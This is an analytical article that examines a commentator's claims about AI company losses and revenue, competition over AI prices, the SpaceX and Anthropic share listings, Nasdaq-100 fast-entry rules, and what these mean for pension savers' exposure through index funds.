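OpenAI lost about $10.9bn in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the $5bn that Dunn had warned of for the whole of 2024. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) derives this figure from profit margins in the Wall Street Journal, and it leaves out some costs. A later article, Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), gives $13.5bn, which probably includes those costs.

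OpenAI's losses have fallen only a little relative to its revenue. A $5bn loss in 2024 would have been $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, and the adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.09. Landymore reports that annualised revenue was $50bn at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20 per cent below the company's target, largely because customers were unimpressed by its newest model. The $50bn is partly a projection of how much customers will use the products. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) notes that OpenAI had given investors a figure $20bn higher only a month before it reported the $50bn in October.

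Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It made an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter, after a profit of $974m in the second, and blamed the change mainly on the expensive short-term computing. Its net loss of $23.3bn greatly overstates how badly the business did, because accounting rules required Anthropic to record a loss as its convertible notes, a form of debt that lenders can exchange for shares, rose in value. The same effect explains most of the $104bn net loss for the first nine months of 2026 that Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes from CNBC.

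Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason for concern. They total about $895bn, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times the company's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over years, but Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing very quickly or keeps finding investors. Its revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second.

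### Dunn's evidence that AI was not much use

Dunn supported his doubts about revenue with signs that customers were losing interest. In the workers' survey, 77 per cent said AI tools added to their workload, and nearly half did not know how to achieve the productivity gains their employers expected. This is reasonable evidence about the tools of early 2024 and how badly some companies introduced them. But the survey doesn't measure how much work people got done, and tools often slow workers down while they are learning to use them.

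Dunn next cites a Morgan Stanley note to investors about a large pharmaceutical company that had cancelled AI tools for 500 workers. An executive compared the slides the tools made to "middle-school presentations". We can't conclude much from one cancellation without knowing how many other customers renewed.

The ten-year forecast that Dunn takes from a Goldman Sachs report appears to come from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Goldman interviewed. Dunn presents this one side of a debate as though the bank had changed its mind, and he does not mention the much more optimistic estimates in the same report. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, so it is too early to call it wrong.

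AI has since become far more capable. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents, programs that do long tasks by themselves, on real freelance projects. At the time, the best agent matched or bettered a human professional's work on 2.5 per cent of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Dunn's view seems to have changed too, since "The silent coup" describes AI as shifting political power, and he introduced the piece to newsletter readers as an investigation of "a transformative technology".

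### Marcus on data and prices

Gary Marcus gave Dunn two reasons to expect trouble. The first was that developers had run out of internet text, but the models kept improving anyway. Developers began training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs correctly, which requires little new human writing. They also built "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

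J.P. Morgan Asset Management notes that reasoning models need more computing for each task, and that many leading models lose money on each interaction. Marcus underestimated how much the models could improve, but part of the improvement came from methods that cost more to run.

His second reason was that Meta was giving its models away, which he compared to Lyft offering free rides while Uber tried to charge for them. The comparison is a little misleading, because anyone who uses a free model still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run it. Customers have also been willing to pay for better models, or Anthropic could not have reached $17bn a quarter.

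Marcus was right that competition would push prices down. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4bn, because greater use added about ten times as much as the cuts removed. OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, though Sam Altman had once called advertising a last resort. That suggests it is hard to earn enough from subscriptions alone, although OpenAI says most of its revenue now comes from businesses.

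### Who keeps the savings

McKinsey's survey of August 2026 found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The Remote Labor Index has risen, but it measures something different from the survey. A company can buy a very capable agent and take years to reorganise its work around it. It may also move money to AI from other software, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management considers it an open question how much of this is happening.

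Even when AI saves money, the savings may not reach the people who paid for the data centres. A company might pay a freelancer $1,000 for a design that an AI agent could produce with $50 of computing. If only one AI company sells such an agent, it might charge $900. If five companies sell equally good ones, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is not much above $50, and the AI industry earns far less for equally useful work. The buyer then keeps most of the saving until its own competitors use the same agents and it has to lower its prices too.

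Cahn made a version of this argument in 2024. The owner of the only railway between two cities can charge a good price, he wrote, but data centres compete to sell much the same thing. He compared them to airlines, which have high fixed costs and usually lose their profits to competition. But lower prices encourage people to use more AI, and if use grows quickly enough, revenue can still rise, as it has at Anthropic.

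A company that stays ahead of its rivals can also avoid the worst price competition, at least for a while. J.P. Morgan Asset Management points out that individual companies can do extremely well even if AI investment as a whole disappoints. In autumn 2026, customers were spending much more with Anthropic but no more with OpenAI, although both companies' models had improved greatly since Dunn's essay.

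## AI company valuations and the pension money that follows them

Most people with a workplace pension own shares in AI companies without having chosen them. Dunn uses SpaceX as his example in *Elon Musk is about to help himself to your retirement fund*, published on 12 June 2026. That day, SpaceX was due to raise $75bn in its first public share sale, at a predicted valuation of $1.7trn. SpaceX launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink, but it also includes Musk's AI business, xAI, and Dunn notes that it described itself to investors as primarily an AI company.

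An index fund holds the companies in a stock-market index in proportion to their weight, without choosing among them. Dunn says that about £11 of every £100 in a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 is effectively invested in Apple. By his figures, British savers have more than £3trn in such "passive" funds and Americans around $21trn. He argues that this money gives large companies an automatic advantage, because a higher valuation brings a larger weight in the index, and the funds then have to buy more of the shares.

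### How much the funds have to buy

The last step of that argument is only partly right. If a fund owns 1 per cent of every company in an index and SpaceX's share price doubles, the fund's holding doubles in value but is still 1 per cent of the company, so the fund doesn't need to buy more shares. It has to buy when a company joins the index, when more of a company's shares start to count towards its weight, or when savers pay in new money.

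Free float is the part of a company's shares that the public can trade. SpaceX's $75bn sale covered only about 4 per cent of the $1.7trn company. Most large indices, including the S&P 500 and MSCI's global ones, count only the free float. If the tradable shares in a global index were worth $100trn, a saver with £50,000 in a fund that follows it would have £850 in SpaceX at the company's headline value, but less than £40 if it were weighted by free float.

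The Nasdaq-100, by contrast, weights companies by the value of all their listed shares, though since May 2026 it has capped that value at three times the free float (Nasdaq, 2026). In its guide to the rules, Nasdaq gives the example of a $1trn company that has floated 6 per cent of its shares, worth $60bn. The index treats it as a $180bn company, which in March 2026 meant a weight of about 1 per cent. Funds tracking the index, with $600bn in assets, would have to buy $6bn of the shares, a tenth of those available.

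### The rules that changed for SpaceX

Dunn says that several indices changed their rules to admit SpaceX sooner. Nasdaq cut the waiting time for very large new companies from at least three months to 15 trading days. It also dropped a requirement that at least 10 per cent of a company's shares be in free float, which SpaceX could not have met. Paul Krugman, in *Elon Musk, Human Ponzi Scheme*, says that FTSE Russell changed its rules too. The S&P 500 kept its rules. According to Quartz (2026), these require a year on the stock market and four consecutive profitable quarters, so SpaceX cannot join before June 2027.

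Critics and defenders of the Nasdaq changes disagree partly because they compare the new rules with different alternatives. Zachary Groz, in the American Prospect, says the exchange artificially inflated SpaceX's footprint in index funds. That is true compared with an index weighted purely by free float, since Nasdaq counts each tradable share up to three times. In its summary of the consultation on the changes, Nasdaq (2026) says this cap is more cautious than the old rule, under which any company with more than 10 per cent in free float entered at its full listed value. That is also true, but the old rule would have kept SpaceX out of the index.

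Nasdaq first proposed a cap of five times free float, then reduced it after hearing from investors. Most of the fund managers who responded supported faster entry. Several individual investors objected that it could steer passive money into overvalued companies before the market had settled on a price. Groz reports that the heads of state pension funds in Oregon, California and New York also opposed the changes. Nasdaq says it acted because companies now stay private for longer and are bigger when they list. It also runs the exchange where SpaceX chose to list, so it had a commercial reason to ease entry to its index.

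### What the funds bought, and at what price

The sale raised $85.7bn after the banks used their option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July. By then the market valued the company at more than $2trn, but its weight in the index was based on a value of roughly $300bn. That weight was about 1.3 per cent, so someone with £100 in a Nasdaq-100 fund had about £1.30 in SpaceX.

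J.P. Morgan estimated that the funds would buy $4.3bn of shares, or 5 per cent of what SpaceX had raised. This may be too low. Quartz says the funds hold $800bn, and 1.3 per cent of that would be about $10bn. An article in Social Europe says that all index funds together bought $20bn of shares, and that they took about a quarter of the shares on the first day. It doesn't explain the estimate, and funds that track the Nasdaq-100 did not need to buy until July.

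The more important purchases came later. Insiders in a newly listed company usually agree not to sell their shares for some months. When this lock-up expires, the free float grows, and so does the company's weight in the index. Business Standard's *SpaceX set to get weighting boost in Nasdaq 100 after index rebalance* (2026) reported that SpaceX's weight would rise from 1.28 to about 2.82 per cent in September. The largest fund tracking the index, the $481bn Invesco QQQ, would have to buy more than $7bn of shares to match that rise.

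Free float is therefore a good answer to Dunn for June 2026, but a weaker one by December. Carter (2026) reports in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* that another 797.6 million shares were due to come out of lock-up on 8 December, leaving about 7.8 billion of the company's 13.6 billion locked into 2027. If the index providers counted all the other shares as free float, the saver with £50,000 in a global fund would have almost £400 in SpaceX, ten times as much as in June. The providers leave out some long-term holdings, so the real figure is probably lower.

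SpaceX's share price fell despite automatic buying. The company sold its shares at $135, and four days later they closed at $211.39, their highest close so far. They were below $135 by early August and closed at $132.01 on 4 December, 38 per cent below the June high. The shares had never traded below $147.11 before SpaceX entered the Nasdaq-100, so funds that bought for its entry had by then lost at least 10 per cent on those purchases. Someone with £100 in such a fund would have lost about 13p as a result.

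Dunn's headline is also misleading about where the money goes. SpaceX received the proceeds of the June sale, but an index fund that buys shares afterwards pays whoever is selling them. Musk cannot sell yet, because all his shares are locked up into 2027. He gains if the buying raises the price, because his shares would be worth more and the company could raise money on better terms.

### A market of $26.5trn

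In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a share sale, SpaceX claimed "a total market opportunity of $26.5 trillion" from AI. Dunn contrasts this with the company's loss of about $5bn in the previous year. Quartz gives the loss as $4.94bn and the revenue as $18.67bn, so revenue was 0.07 per cent of the opportunity SpaceX claimed.

Dunn says $26.5trn equals more than a fifth of the world's economic activity. That compares sales with gross domestic product, or GDP, which counts only value added. If a carpenter buys £60 of timber from a forester and sells a table for £100, the carpenter adds £40 of value and the forester £60. GDP rises by £100, but the two businesses' sales total £160. Worldwide, total sales are roughly twice GDP, so a market of $26.5trn would be closer to a tenth of everything businesses sell. Dunn's remark that SpaceX would "make a lot more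 money than Europe" has the same problem.

A market opportunity is an estimate of what every company in the market could sell between them, not a forecast. Dunn acknowledges this when he writes "if it were to fully capture" the market, but his suspicion is still reasonable. To win even 1 per cent of such a market, SpaceX would need sales of $265bn a year, 14 times its revenue in 2025. A tenth of the world's sales is also an extraordinary amount to expect customers to spend on AI.

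### Stories and fundamentals

Dunn concludes that "telling the market an exciting story" now matters much more than fundamentals, meaning a company's revenue, profits and assets. He calls this "narrative economics". The economist Robert Shiller, who made the phrase popular, used it for the study of how stories spread and affect the economy, whether or not they outweigh profits.

SpaceX's first week of trading supports Dunn. The offer price valued the company at about 95 times its 2025 revenue. Its value rose by a trillion dollars within four days, and nothing it could have done in that time would explain the gain. Tesla, Musk's car company, is evidence that such valuations can last. Social Europe notes that Toyota sells six times as many cars as Tesla but is worth a third as much. Krugman compares Musk to a Ponzi scheme, because faith in Musk raises share prices and the higher prices strengthen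 the faith. The comparison is unfair to a company with real customers, and Krugman himself calls Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, a viable business.

Dunn's claim fits the following six months less well. In the third quarter, SpaceX's revenue rose 161 per cent to $14.6bn and it made an operating profit of $2.8bn, yet its shares were below their offer price in December. Investors were paying much less for each dollar of revenue, though the story was as exciting as ever. They also reacted on 4 December to OpenAI's stalled revenue, which would be odd if fundamentals hardly mattered.

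A young company's value depends mostly on profits it has not yet made, so investors need a story about its future to value it. That story can also change the company's fundamentals. SpaceX raised more than four times its 2025 revenue by selling about 5 per cent of itself, and it can spend that money on data centres that a company with a less appealing story could not afford. Dunn's distinction between story and fundamentals is therefore less sharp than he suggests, but this doesn't make SpaceX a good investment.

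SpaceX and Anthropic have listed at high valuations, and OpenAI is expected to follow. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued it at about $1.5trn, and raised $81.3bn, more than SpaceX initially raised. According to 中财网's *Anthropic纳入纳指100 被动买入或远不及预期* (2026), the shares fell as low as $73.85 and then climbed to around $117. The higher price implies a value of about $2.1trn. OpenAI is still private. Paul Armstrong, in *British pensions are about to bankroll the American tech revolution*, puts its valuation at around $850bn after a funding round in March 2026, and Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year.

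The table compares these values with each company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four.

| Company | Value | Run-rate revenue | Value as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (4 December 2026) | $1.8trn | $58bn | 31 |
| Anthropic (early December 2026) | about $2.1trn | $68bn | 31 |
| OpenAI (value from March 2026) | about $850bn | $40bn | 21 |

Nvidia, which is far more profitable than any of them, was worth less than nine times its run-rate revenue in late November. The higher multiples make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast. SpaceX expects its revenue to reach about $140bn a year by early 2027. Carter calculates that even then, the company would be worth almost 85 times its yearly profit after tax at its current operating margin.

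According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), Anthropic will join the index on 21 December under the same fast-track rules. Estimates of how much stock index funds will have to buy range from $6bn to $12.7bn, and 中财网 attributes the lower figure to the cap on companies with little free float. If the price stays near $117, the funds will pay about 40 per cent more than investors in the original sale did.

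### Who would bear a fall

The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 Financial Stability Report that share prices were materially stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. It said American shares were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. Several of the companies it was worried about have since come to make up a larger share of savers' funds.

SpaceX itself is a small part of the danger. If it collapsed completely, a saver with £50,000 in a global index fund would lose a few hundred pounds at most. American shares make up roughly 60 per cent of a typical global index, so about £24 of every £100 in the fund is invested in the ten companies that dominate the S&P 500. If their shares halved and nothing else moved, the same saver would lose £6,000.

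If all of Dunn's £3trn were in global share funds, about £720bn would be in those ten companies, and savers would lose £360bn if the companies' share prices halved. This is a very rough ceiling on Britain's exposure through passive funds. The true figure is lower because many of these funds hold bonds or British shares. But a crash would also pull down other companies' shares, as happened after 2000.

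The loss would fall unevenly. In most modern workplace pensions, retirement income depends on the value of the investments. A 30-year-old would have decades to recover and would be buying at lower prices in the meantime. Someone about to retire might not have time to recover, although many schemes move older members into bonds. Other schemes promise a set income, and employers and working members have to cover most of any shortfall. One of these is the Universities Superannuation Scheme, Britain's largest pension fund. An earlier New Statesman article reported that it had money in a fund whose fifth-largest holding was Tesla.

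### Whether savers can opt out

Dunn tells readers that they can't avoid SpaceX unless they manage all their own investments, which he calls "a terrible idea". He is right that few people could trace every holding in a workplace pension, but he leaves out the choices in between. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 will hold no SpaceX shares until at least the summer of 2027. Many workplace schemes also let members switch to funds that hold British shares or bonds, or that exclude certain companies on ethical grounds. People who manage their own pension accounts can buy index funds that give every company the same weight, which reduces their dependence on the largest companies.

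These alternatives have drawbacks. The S&P 500 avoids SpaceX but is heavily exposed to Nvidia and Microsoft, and a fund without American shares would have missed most of the gains of recent years. Specialised funds also tend to charge more. If a plain index fund charges 0.1 per cent a year and a more selective one charges 0.7 per cent, the saver with £50,000 pays an extra £300 a year for the selective fund. That is eight times what the same saver would have held in SpaceX in June through a global fund weighted by free float.

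Dunn himself defends index funds, noting that about 90 per cent of professional stock-pickers fail to beat the market. The exact figure varies by country and period, but most fail because professional investors own so much of the market that their average return before costs has to be close to the market's, and their higher charges then pull most of them below it. Index fund investors can also benefit from the winners without identifying them in advance. The rules that now put SpaceX into people's pensions also put Nvidia there before its value multiplied.

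Index funds depend on other investors to set sensible prices, which is a weakness when a company enters an index after only a twentieth of its shares have traded for three weeks. They also cannot sell a company's shares because they dislike how it is run. Musk has about 82 per cent of the votes at SpaceX. Groz reports that the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents dozens of retirement funds and other large investors, objected to his control over the board and to a requirement that shareholders take almost all disputes to a new specialist court in Texas. An ordinary fund manager with those objections could refuse to buy the shares, but a Nasdaq-100 fund has to hold them for as long as SpaceX stays in the index.
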